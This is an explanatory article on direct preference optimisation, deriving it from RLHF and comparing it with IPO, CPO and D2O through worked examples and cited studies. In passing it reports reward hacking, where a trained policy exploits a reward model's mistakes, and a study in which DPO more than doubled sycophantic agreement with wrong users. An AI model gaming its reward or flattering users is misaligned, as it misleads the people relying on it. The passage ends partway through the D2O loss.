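# Direct preference optimisation and its distributional variants: how the losses are related and what that implies for training stability

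## Background: learning from preference comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first trains a separate model to score responses and then trains the language model to earn high scores. Several later methods compare sets or distributions of responses instead of single pairs. *Distributional Dispreference Optimization* (D2O, 2024), which introduced one of them, claims that the method's loss is an upper bound on DPO's and that the method trains more stably and converges faster. Checking those claims requires a little probability theory, one inequality about averages, and a precise definition of "stable".

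### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. Responses of realistic length have very small probabilities, such as about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for two hundred tokens at 0.5 each, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

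The usual notation for the probability of response y to prompt x is π(y | x). Here π stands for *policy*, a reinforcement learning term that in this context means the language model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

Pretraining on a large body of text first produces a base model, which continues a prompt rather than answering it (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers then trains it to respond to instructions. Preference training normally begins with two copies of the fine-tuned model. One copy is the policy, whose weights change. The other is the *reference policy*, π_ref, which stays frozen and from which the policy should not stray too far.

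### From comparisons to rewards

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w and l for "winner" and "loser"). In the original procedure, the fine-tuned model generates two responses and a person picks the better one. People can often make this choice reliably even when they could not write the ideal answer or score its quality numerically (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*, chapter on preference training).

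Many preference pairs now involve no human judgement. For 125,000 of the pairs used to train the open model Olmo 3, the preferred response came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). Two teams using the same loss can get different models just because they construct their pairs differently. Zhao argues that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the model may learn only coarse distinctions, while pairs that are too similar tend to have noisy labels.

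To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how they arise. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison. It assumes that each response has a hidden number, its reward r(x, y), and sets

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) gives the second form. A reward difference of 0 means a probability of one half. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

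Only the difference counts. Adding 100 to the rewards of both responses changes nothing, and the same goes for any amount that depends on the prompt alone. Pairwise data therefore cannot reveal whether a response is good in absolute terms, only whether it beats another response to the same prompt. (DPO's derivation depends on exactly this indifference.)

The Bradley-Terry model is more a convenience than a theory of judgement. Real labels also reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and honest disagreement. The model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent someone who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zhao defends it on the modest ground that it yields a simple loss.

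### The two-stage method

The first stage of RLHF fits a reward model, a network with parameters φ that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number. Training minimises

L(φ) = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ],

where E denotes the average over the preference data. For a single pair the loss is 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. DPO uses the same function, −log σ, with a different quantity inside it.

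The second stage trains the policy to produce responses that score well without drifting too far from the reference:

maximise over π: E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π.

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ],

summed over all responses y. The logarithm inside the sum is the *log-ratio* of a response, so the divergence is the average log-ratio of the responses that the policy generates. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The constant β sets its price.

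Suppose only two responses exist, the reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Moving the policy to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the average reward by 0.4 and creates a divergence of 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, far less than the gain, so the move is worth making. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, more than the gain, though a smaller move would still raise the reward by more than the penalty.

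Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from putting all its probability on a few high-scoring answers. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this pipeline produced InstructGPT, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models guided only by a prompt.

### Why researchers thought it costly and unstable

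Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for the second stage, needs fresh responses from the policy throughout training, and generating text is slow. It also needs a critic, an extra network that predicts how much reward to expect (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). PPO therefore uses four networks in total, namely the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the critic.

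The instability comes from noise in the gradient estimate. A response is a string of discrete tokens, so the algorithm cannot differentiate the reward through it and has to estimate the gradient from samples. For example, a prompt might have two possible responses, each with probability 0.5, with rewards of 101 and 100. The basic estimator samples one response and multiplies its reward by the gradient of its log-probability. If the only parameter is the log-odds between the two responses, that gradient is +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second, so a sample gives either +50.5 or −50. The average is 0.25, which is correct, but both possible samples are far from it. Subtracting 100.5 from both rewards makes every sample give exactly 0.25.

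Adding the same offset to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the best policy, but it can make the gradient estimates noisy. Rafailov and colleagues identify a term in the RLHF objective that depends only on the prompt. Omitting it does not change the optimum but can give the gradient a high variance. A critic can estimate the term, but training the critic is a second learning problem that may itself go badly. Rafailov and colleagues reach this diagnosis through algebra, not by measuring how noisy PPO is in practice.

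The paper that introduced DPO contains some indirect evidence that PPO's optimisation is itself a problem. In a task of writing positive film reviews with GPT-2-large, a small language model, PPO reached a lower reward than DPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO used the true reward function instead of a learned one. Errors in a reward model cannot explain that result. But the evidence comes from one small task, and the researchers who ran the experiment were proposing DPO as an alternative to PPO.

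Other complaints concern the trained policy. It may exploit the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking), or its output may narrow to a few patterns (mode collapse). *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, calls RLHF "fiddly" and lists both problems as documented failures.

DPO removes the separate reward model and the sampling loop by using β times the log-ratio as the score. It has not displaced reinforcement learning, and several recent recipes use both. In *Olmo 3* (2025), DPO sits between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, and it gives the later stage a better starting point than fine-tuning alone. Mistral reverses the order for the reasoning models in *Ministral 3* (2026), ending with an online form of DPO in which the current policy generates both responses in each pair. Xu, Turki and colleagues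 (2026) also ran DPO after reinforcement learning in *Apertus 1.5*, and report that their average score on development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Thomson* (2026) describes two DPO stages, the second of which prepares the model for reinforcement learning on research tasks with search tools. NVIDIA instead retains RLHF as a separate reinforcement-learning stage in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and centres the post-training in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on distillation from specialised teacher models.

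### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that for a convex function f,

average of f(z) ≥ f(average of z).

For f(z) = z² and the numbers 1 and 3, the average of the squares is 5 and the square of the average is 4. The difference, here 1, is the *Jensen gap*. It is zero when all the numbers are equal. A concave function curves the other way, so the average of its values is at most its value at the average.

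The preference loss is −log σ(z), where z is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score. This loss is convex, so its average over several pairs is at least the loss at their average z. For example, if z is −2 on one pair and +2 on another, the average loss is 1.13, while the loss at the average z of 0 is 0.69. The gap, 0.43 here, tends to grow as the values of z spread out, but it cannot exceed one eighth of their variance because the second derivative of −log σ is at most one quarter.

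So averaging before applying the loss function gives a different value from averaging afterwards. DPO averages afterwards, while some distributional methods average first. Whether the resulting loss is an upper bound on DPO's, a lower bound, or neither depends on exactly what is averaged.

### Three meanings of "stability"

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "stable" in their abstract, and later use the same word for win rates that stay steady during training at different sampling temperatures (settings that make generation more or less random). Both uses are acceptable, but comparing the stability of two losses requires a more precise definition, and there are three candidates.

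Stability can mean low noise, where the loss and its gradient vary little between batches for a given policy. It can also mean fast convergence, where some stated quantity approaches its final value quickly. Convergence speed should be compared in both steps and compute, since a method that processes ten responses per prompt may need fewer steps than DPO and still use more compute. Stability can also mean the absence of collapse, where the model keeps its general abilities and still produces coherent text.

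A method can have any of these without the others. If the learning rate is a thousand times too low, the loss curve will be smooth and the model will stay intact, but it will learn almost nothing. The estimator that returned +50.5 or −50 is extremely noisy, yet with small enough steps it still moves the policy in the right direction on average.

DPO can converge and still leave a model less capable than before. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A first attempt at DPO converged, but the resulting model was less accurate on benchmarks than the fine-tuned model it had started from. The same recipe did not cause this drop in a model without experts. The team then switched off two mechanisms that spread work evenly across the experts, and DPO with the same loss preserved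 the model's reasoning.

A well-behaved loss curve is also weak evidence against collapse. *MINT* (2026) reports DPO training on 1,956 pairs of emotional-support responses. The validation loss fell from 0.69, its value when the policy still matches the reference, to 0.34, and the lead of preferred over rejected responses grew steadily to about 1.8. The paper takes this as a sign of "stable optimization", and it is good evidence of convergence. But the lead can grow while both responses become less probable, provided the rejected one falls faster, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out in its account of DPO. Researchers can detect this only by checking the probabilities of the preferred responses themselves, and they need benchmarks or samples of text to detect a loss of ability.

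The source of the responses can matter as much as the loss. In *Ministral 3*, Mistral's team found online generation particularly useful against answers that never end. Xu and colleagues found that online DPO alone made their larger model's answers short and brittle, which they fixed by first running ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. After both stages, the share of degenerate outputs had fallen from 10.6% to 3.3%. The models and judges differed, so the two results do not contradict each other, but neither follows from the form of the DPO loss.

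Training can also pass all three tests and still teach something unwanted. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with a user who is wrong) more than doubled after DPO in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. With the same DPO loss, training only on pairs that another language model had judged led to a lower rate than training only on pairs built from a large and a small model, so the difference came from the data.

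## How direct preference optimisation is derived from the reward-model objective

DPO starts from the problem in RLHF's second stage, which is to maximise reward minus the KL penalty. For a fixed reward, this problem has an exact solution that can be written as a formula but is infeasible to compute. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train towards that solution without computing it.

### The optimal policy for a given reward

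Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. The reward and the penalty are both averages over responses from π, so the objective is the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ], with y drawn from π.

Now construct a new distribution. Multiply each reference probability by exp(r/β), then divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

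The total Z(x) is the *partition function*. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r turns the objective into

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only optimum, and the maximum value is β · log Z(x).

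Z(x) is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of 200 tokens.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
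| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 | −0.027 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 | 0.973 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 2.793, whose logarithm is 1.027. Each log-ratio equals the reward minus 1.027, so the log-ratios of neighbouring rows differ by exactly 1, as the rewards do.

The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and a divergence of 0.32, which gives an objective of 1.03, compared with 0.70 for the reference policy. A policy that always answers C gets the full reward of 2, but its divergence of 1.61 reduces its objective to 0.39, below that of the reference policy. As β decreases, the optimal policy puts more probability on C, from 0.23 at β = 10 to 0.9999 at β = 0.1.

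Response B's reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.7, but its optimal probability is slightly below its reference probability because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · log Z, which is 1.027 here. If annotators prefer B to A, the optimal policy still makes B slightly less likely than the reference policy does. Some likelihood displacement (a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the margin grows) is therefore compatible with reaching the optimum.

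### From the optimal policy to a loss

The expression for the reward still contains the unknown log Z(x), but that term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry reward difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β · log[ π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ] − β · log[ π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ] ).

In the example, C's log-ratio exceeds A's by 2, which gives a preference probability of σ(2) = 0.88. The rewards give the same number.

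This equation describes the optimal policy for people's true reward, which nobody has. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts π to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. The result is the DPO loss:

L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ(z) ], with z = β · log[ π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ] − β · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ].

Beta times the log-ratio is the *implicit reward* of a response, and z is the *margin*. The loss is instance-level, meaning that training computes it on each pair separately and then averages the results. The policy normally starts as a copy of the reference, so every margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69.

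This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward in place of the reward network's output. DPO therefore fits a reward model rather than maximising a reward. The optimal policy for that reward model is the network being trained, so the second stage of RLHF is unnecessary.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that requiring the reward to have the form β · log(π / π_ref) rules out no reward functions that matter, as long as β is positive and the reference gives every response a probability above zero. Any set of all the rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent offset contains exactly one of this form. In the example, it is the original rewards minus 1.027. The cancellation also works for complete rankings of several responses under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer lists.

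### The gradient and its weight

The derivative of −log σ(z) with respect to z is −σ(−z). The reference probabilities are constants, so only the policy's own log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of z. Together these give

∇L_DPO = −β · E[ σ(−z) · ( ∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x) ) ].

(The original paper's appendix reverses the sign inside σ, but the formula in its main text is right.)

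A step of gradient descent thus pushes towards a higher probability for the preferred response and a lower one for the rejected response, with the same weight on both. The weight σ(−z) is the probability that the implicit reward model assigns to the rejected response being the better one. It is 0.5 at the start of training, rises to 0.88 for a pair with a margin of −2, and falls to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the implicit reward model orders wrongly therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate. DPO gives each pair its own weight, but a method that averages several responses before applying σ does not.

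The weight never reaches zero, so something else has to stop the margin from growing. In the theory, conflicting labels do this. Suppose a share p of annotators prefers y₁ to y₂ and the rest prefer y₂. With z now standing for the implicit reward of y₁ minus that of y₂, the average push on z is proportional to

p · σ(−z) − (1 − p) · σ(z) = p − σ(z).

It vanishes when σ(z) = p. For p = 0.88 that happens at z = 2.

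Beta determines how far the policy has to move to reach z = 2, because the difference between the two log-ratios is z/β. At β = 1 the difference is 2, and the odds of y₁ against y₂ grow by a factor of 7.4. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov et al., the difference is 20 and the factor is almost 500 million. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a difference of 20 spread over two hundred tokens averages only 0.1 per token.

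### What the equivalence requires

Rafailov and colleagues claim that DPO optimises the same objective as RLHF. As usually stated, the claim requires that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy class contains the optimal policy π*, and that the data compare enough of the possible responses.

DPO and RLHF can be equivalent even when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that if some finite reward function minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, then DPO and RLHF with that reward share the same optimal policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reaches the same result for annotators who disagree with one another, provided both methods use the same β. Both methods fit the same function of reward differences to the same labels, so a mismatch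 between the model and people's preferences leads to the same errors in each.

With the Bradley-Terry model, neither DPO nor reward-model training followed by RL can capture cyclic preferences. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.75, and every pair is equally common in the data. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward, so both methods return the reference policy unchanged.

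Azar and colleagues also report an example with four responses in which the fourth beats each of the others with probability 0.75, but DPO at a low β picks the first. The first response beats the second with probability 0.99 but loses to the third and fourth. This result is hard to reconcile with the DPO loss. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their share of wins, which puts the fourth clearly first. The reported choice probably depends on how they sampled the pairs or ran the optimisation.

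The premise about the class of policies is more likely to fail, because the derivation allows π to be any distribution, while a real network has a limited number of parameters that all prompts share. Suppose that in the three-response example the network cannot change the odds between A and B, which stay at 5 to 3. Given the true rewards, the best such policy under the RLHF objective gives C a probability of 0.56. DPO gives C a probability of 0.51 if the data contain all three pairs equally often, and 0.65 if they contain only comparisons between C and A. Without the restriction, the RLHF objective and DPO trained on all three pairs would produce the same policy, and DPO trained only on comparisons between C and A would still get the odds between those two right. How much this matters for a network with billions of parameters is an empirical question.

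### Coverage: only the margin enters the loss

The last of those cases violates the third premise. If annotators compare only C and A, any policy that gives C odds of 2.96 to 1 against A minimises the DPO loss. The optimal policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) has those odds, but so does the policy (0.018, 0.929, 0.053), which answers B 93% of the time although no annotator judged B. Both policies have a margin of 2 and the same loss. The RLHF objective, computed with the true rewards, is 1.03 for the first policy and 0.11 for the second.

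DPO's loss depends on the two responses only through the margin. Adding the same number to both log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged, so it does not measure how probable either response is in absolute terms. In the second policy, the preferred response's probability has dropped from 0.2 to 0.053, even though the margin is exactly right.

Azar and colleagues give a similar example with infinitely many optima, and prove that their own loss has a unique optimum if the sampled responses cover everything the reference policy can produce. No language dataset comes close to that coverage. A typical one has two responses per prompt, while there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible responses of two hundred tokens.

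RLHF's preference data are also incomplete, so its reward model has to extrapolate to unseen responses. But RLHF measures the KL divergence on responses that the policy currently generates, so it penalises drift towards an unseen response as soon as the policy starts to produce it. Liu and colleagues describe DPO as including the KL constraint implicitly, through the reference model in its loss. That is true at the optimum if the preference data cover all responses. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that it generally fails in practice, because DPO keeps the *ratio* of two response probabilities near its reference value without keeping each probability near its own reference value, and the data almost never supply enough constraints to make the optimum unique.

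Rafailov and colleagues recommend sampling both responses from the reference policy. When the model that generated the data is unavailable, they first fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses. Both measures reduce the mismatch between the data and the reference policy, but neither adds comparisons for unjudged responses.

### When preferences are nearly certain

The theorem of Azar and colleagues assumes that a finite reward minimises the loss. Their main objection to DPO concerns what happens when no finite reward does.

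If people always prefer y₁ to y₂, the Bradley-Terry model can only match them with an infinite reward difference. The optimal policy then gives y₂ a probability of zero for any finite β. The effect builds gradually as the preference probability approaches 1. Limiting the change in the odds between two responses to a factor of 2 requires a β of about 6.6 when that probability is 0.99, and 13.3 when it is 0.9999.

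Real preferences are seldom that certain, but small samples make them look so. If 80% of people prefer y₁, three annotators will unanimously choose it about half the time. A dataset with one label per pair shows unanimous agreement on every pair. A sufficiently flexible policy can then always lower the loss by increasing the margins, so the loss has no minimum, and the policy that comes out depends on the learning rate and on when training stops. (A network that shares parameters across prompts may still have a finite minimum if similar pairs carry opposite labels.)

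β still affects an actual training run. A margin of 4 requires a log-ratio difference of 40 at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 1, so two runs with these values that stop at the same loss will have moved very different distances from the reference. However, β is no longer guaranteed to set a final distance. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy.

They also explain that RLHF may suffer less from the same labels because its reward model usually underfits, partly because practitioners regularise it. The rewards therefore remain finite, and the KL penalty still constrains the policy. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) makes the same point: removing the separate reward model also removes a source of regularisation. The two methods share an optimum in theory but can behave differently because RLHF does not reach the exact optimum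 of its first stage.

Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which the objective counts preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, maximising reward amounts to maximising the average of log[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that people prefer the policy's response to one from the distribution that produced the data. On this scale, an increase from 0.5 to 0.73 is worth as much as one from 0.98 to 0.993, and there is no upper limit. Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the average of p itself, minus the usual penalty. Because p cannot exceed 1, the penalty always retains some influence. In the notation used here, the loss on a dataset is, up to a constant factor,

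L_IPO(π) = E[ ( z/β − 1/(2β) )² ].

IPO is therefore a regression that pulls every margin towards 1/2, penalising margins above that target as well as below it. If two responses have equal reference probabilities and one is always preferred, DPO's optimum gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at any β, whereas IPO's gives it σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.51 at β = 10.

Azar and colleagues also ran both losses on three responses, A, B and C, with a dataset in which A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. After 18,000 optimisation steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on A for every β they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference as β grew. These experiments confirm the algebra, but Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

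IPO also has weaknesses. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) argues that a single target margin pushes too hard on pairs whose responses are nearly equal in quality and too little on pairs with a clear winner. This objection is strongest when each pair has one label. With repeated labels on an isolated pair, the target becomes p − 1/2, which reflects how divided people are. Like DPO's loss, IPO's depends only on the margin, so it does not register changes in absolute probabilities that leave the margin the same. IPO's objective also compares the policy with the distribution that produced the data, so the optimum can change with that distribution. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses this dependence for both IPO and DPO.

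IPO fixes a real defect in DPO, but that does not necessarily produce a better model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several preference losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers to user requests, IPO had a length-controlled win rate of 20.4% and DPO 25.1%. On Arena-Hard, IPO scored 26.9% and DPO 28.9%, with overlapping confidence intervals. These benchmarks do not measure distance from the reference, which IPO is meant to control, but the results give no sign that unlimited margins were lowering DPO's scores.

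### Does the reference policy have to agree with the labels?

Yang and colleagues ran that comparison to support a broader claim, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a condition on the reference policy. For a preferred and a rejected response, the formula for the optimal policy gives

log[ π*(y_w | x) / π*(y_l | x) ] = log[ π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] + ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / β.

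If the reference model gives the rejected response a high enough probability relative to the preferred one, the left side is negative, and even the RLHF optimum gives the rejected response more probability than the preferred one. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if this happens for no pair in the dataset.

The three-response example with β = 4 is a counterexample to the "only if" part. The RLHF optimum gives B only 0.77 times the probability of A, although B has the higher reward, so the condition fails. With these rewards, 73% of annotators prefer B to A. DPO trained on their labels stops at a margin of 1, which corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 0.25 and gives the same probability ratio of 0.77 as the RLHF optimum.

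Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimum favours. They attribute the difference to the fact that DPO keeps pushing the margin up. In their proof, they start from the RLHF optimum, shift some probability from the rejected to the preferred response, and show that the DPO loss falls. But the calculation includes only labels that favour the preferred response and never uses the condition on the reference policy, so it would work equally well on pairs covered by the theorem's equivalence claim. The divergence comes from one-sided labels, an objection Azar and colleagues had already raised.

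A policy can have a positive margin on a pair, and so a loss below 0.69, while still being more likely to produce the rejected response than the preferred one. Yang and colleagues found that the reference policy's log-probability gaps between preferred and rejected responses had a standard deviation of 47. If a gap starts at −47 and β is 0.1, the margin has to reach 4.7 before the preferred response becomes the more likely one, and by then the gradient weight has fallen to 0.009.

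They also report that 45.5% of the pairs violate their condition, but that number depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. In their calculation, the reward difference divided by β averages 0.20, so at β = 0.1 the average reward difference is 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would then choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. Length probably matters as well. Adding 68 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, lowers a response's log-probability by 47, so a reference policy can give a good answer a lower probability simply because it is longer.

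The proposed remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts an extra amount from each margin inside the loss, and subtracts more when the reference policy gives the two responses low probabilities. As printed, this amount is proportional to the inverse of a whole response's probability. That inverse is enormous for realistic text, so the implementation presumably rescales it. To test CPO, the reference policy was damaged by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, and the rest was used for training. DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0% respectively, and CPO reached 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%.

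CPO clearly did better from a poor starting point, but it is less certain why. In a separate test with the undamaged model, Yang and colleagues replaced every negative reference gap in the DPO loss with zero, which removes the defect they describe. That version reached 23.9% and CPO reached 34.0%, so most of CPO's advantage over it must come from something else. They also did not train an RLHF model from the damaged references, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether DPO departs from RLHF or both suffer from a bad reference.

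## Distributional Dispreference Optimization: preferring a distribution to a set of bad responses

DPO treats each preferred response as an example of what to make more likely, but in safety data many preferred responses are themselves harmful. *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced D2O, therefore keeps only the responses that people labelled as harmful and replaces the preferred ones with text generated by the model itself.

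### Harmful responses on both sides

The training data come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 response pairs with human safety labels. Both responses are unsafe in 47.08% of the pairs, so almost half of the preferred responses carry an unsafe label. In 37.24%, only the preferred response is safe, and in the remaining 15.68% both are safe. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how to cut a neighbour's brake lines, and both answers explain how. Duan and colleagues quote a similar breakdown for the safety data behind Llama 2, where both responses are unsafe in 35% of the pairs.

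An annotator can correctly label one of two unsafe responses as less harmful than the other. Duan and colleagues call a preferred response noisy if it is toxic or if it is more harmful than the rejected one, so their definition covers both correct comparisons and wrong labels. A wrong label reverses the direction of DPO's gradient, whereas a correct comparison between two harmful answers gives accurate information about their relative rewards. It gives no information about a refusal, because the annotator never saw one. This is the coverage problem again, and each gradient step also pushes towards making a harmful answer more likely.

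The evidence for wrong labels is weaker. A reward model scored the preferred response higher in only 55.35% of the pairs, but another model, trained on the dataset's own safety labels, did so in 70.44% of held-out pairs, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the first model. Tests with language models as judges are also inconclusive. GPT-3.5-Turbo chose the preferred response 56.00% of the time and GPT-4 chose it 47.60% of the time.

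The toxicity figures are hard to reconcile. A classifier trained to detect harmful answers flagged 8.03% of the preferred responses, 46.65% of the responses that people marked unsafe, and 40.71% of the whole dataset. If preferred responses make up half the dataset, the classifier would have to flag 73% of the other half to reach that overall rate, far more than it flagged among the responses marked unsafe. The three numbers may come from different samples. The human labels are better evidence that many preferred responses are harmful.

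Duan and colleagues argue that rejected responses are more trustworthy because people recognise bad things more readily than good ones, a claim they take from psychology. The classifier results only weakly support this, since 46.65% is not much higher than 40.71%. The paper lists as a limitation that it does not study noise in the rejected responses.

The simplest way to use only rejected responses is to delete the preferred response's term from the DPO loss. For one prompt this leaves

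log( 1 + [ π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ]^β ).

The loss keeps falling as the rejected response becomes less likely, and reaches zero only when that response's probability reaches zero. The loss doesn't determine where the lost probability goes, so it could go to good answers, other harmful answers or gibberish. Duan and colleagues warn of "catastrophic unlearning", and D2O adds anchor responses (the model's own generations) to prevent it.

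### Generation with distributional control

The idea of controlling a whole distribution comes from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020), which calls its method generation with distributional control (GDC). The user chooses features of a text and sets the average each should have over everything the model writes. For example, the user might want every text to be about sports and half to mention a female character. The sports requirement is a *pointwise* constraint, because one can check each text separately. The female-character requirement is a *distributional* constraint, which no single text can satisfy or violate.

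Many distributions may meet the constraints. GDC picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. In the notation used so far, and leaving out the prompt, it has the form

p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( λ · φ(y) ) / Z,

where φ(y) is the list of feature values for the text y, λ holds one number per feature, and Z is the partition function. Suppose the original model mentions a female character in 20% of its texts and the target is 50%. Then λ is log 4, or 1.39. Texts with a female character become 2.5 times as likely, all others become 0.625 times as likely, and within each group the texts keep their relative probabilities. If all constraints are pointwise, GDC removes every text that violates them and scales up the rest.

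To find λ, Khalifa and colleagues draw texts from the original model, weight each by exp(λ · φ(y)), and adjust λ until the weighted feature averages match their targets. The later toolkit *disco* (2023) describes this adjustment as gradient descent, where the gradient is the current average minus the target, so λ falls when a feature is too common. The formula for p gives the relative probability of two texts but no way to generate them, so a second stage trains a policy to approximate p.

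The formula is the same as the one for the optimal RLHF policy, with λ · φ(y) in place of r/β. In RLHF the practitioner sets the strength of the change by choosing β, whereas in GDC it depends on λ, which the target averages determine.

### The reward of a distribution

D2O defines the reward of a distribution q as the average reward of the responses drawn from it:

r(q) = E[ r(x, y) ], with y drawn from q.

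Let μ be the distribution of rejected responses for a prompt. Averaging DPO's expression for the reward over π* and over μ, then subtracting, removes log Z(x):

r(π*) − r(μ) = β · E_π*[ log( π* / π_ref ) ] − β · E_μ[ log( π* / π_ref ) ].

The subscripts show which distribution the responses come from. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose annotators have rejected only A. The optimal policy has an average reward of 1.35 and A has a reward of 0. The average log-ratios are 0.32 for the optimal policy and −1.03 for A, so they also differ by 1.35.

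D2O then assumes that a Bradley-Terry model governs preferences between distributions, so that the probability of preferring π to μ is σ( r(π) − r(μ) ). It treats the model's own output as better than the rejected response on every prompt, although no annotator compared distributions. Because these labels are one-sided by construction, Azar and colleagues' objection to DPO's unlimited margins fully applies.

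### The loss

For each prompt x with rejected response y_l, D2O uses K anchor responses y₁, …, y_K and minimises

L_D2O(π) = −E[ log σ(z) ], with z = (β / K) · Σ log[ π(y_i | x) / π_ref⁻(y_i | x) ] − α · log[ π(y_l | x) / π_ref⁺(y_l | x) ].

The sum runs over the K anchors. The constant β scales their average log-ratio and α scales the log-ratio of the rejected response, whereas DPO uses β for both. The margin z is distributional because it contains the average log-ratio of a set of responses rather than the log-ratio of a single preferred one.

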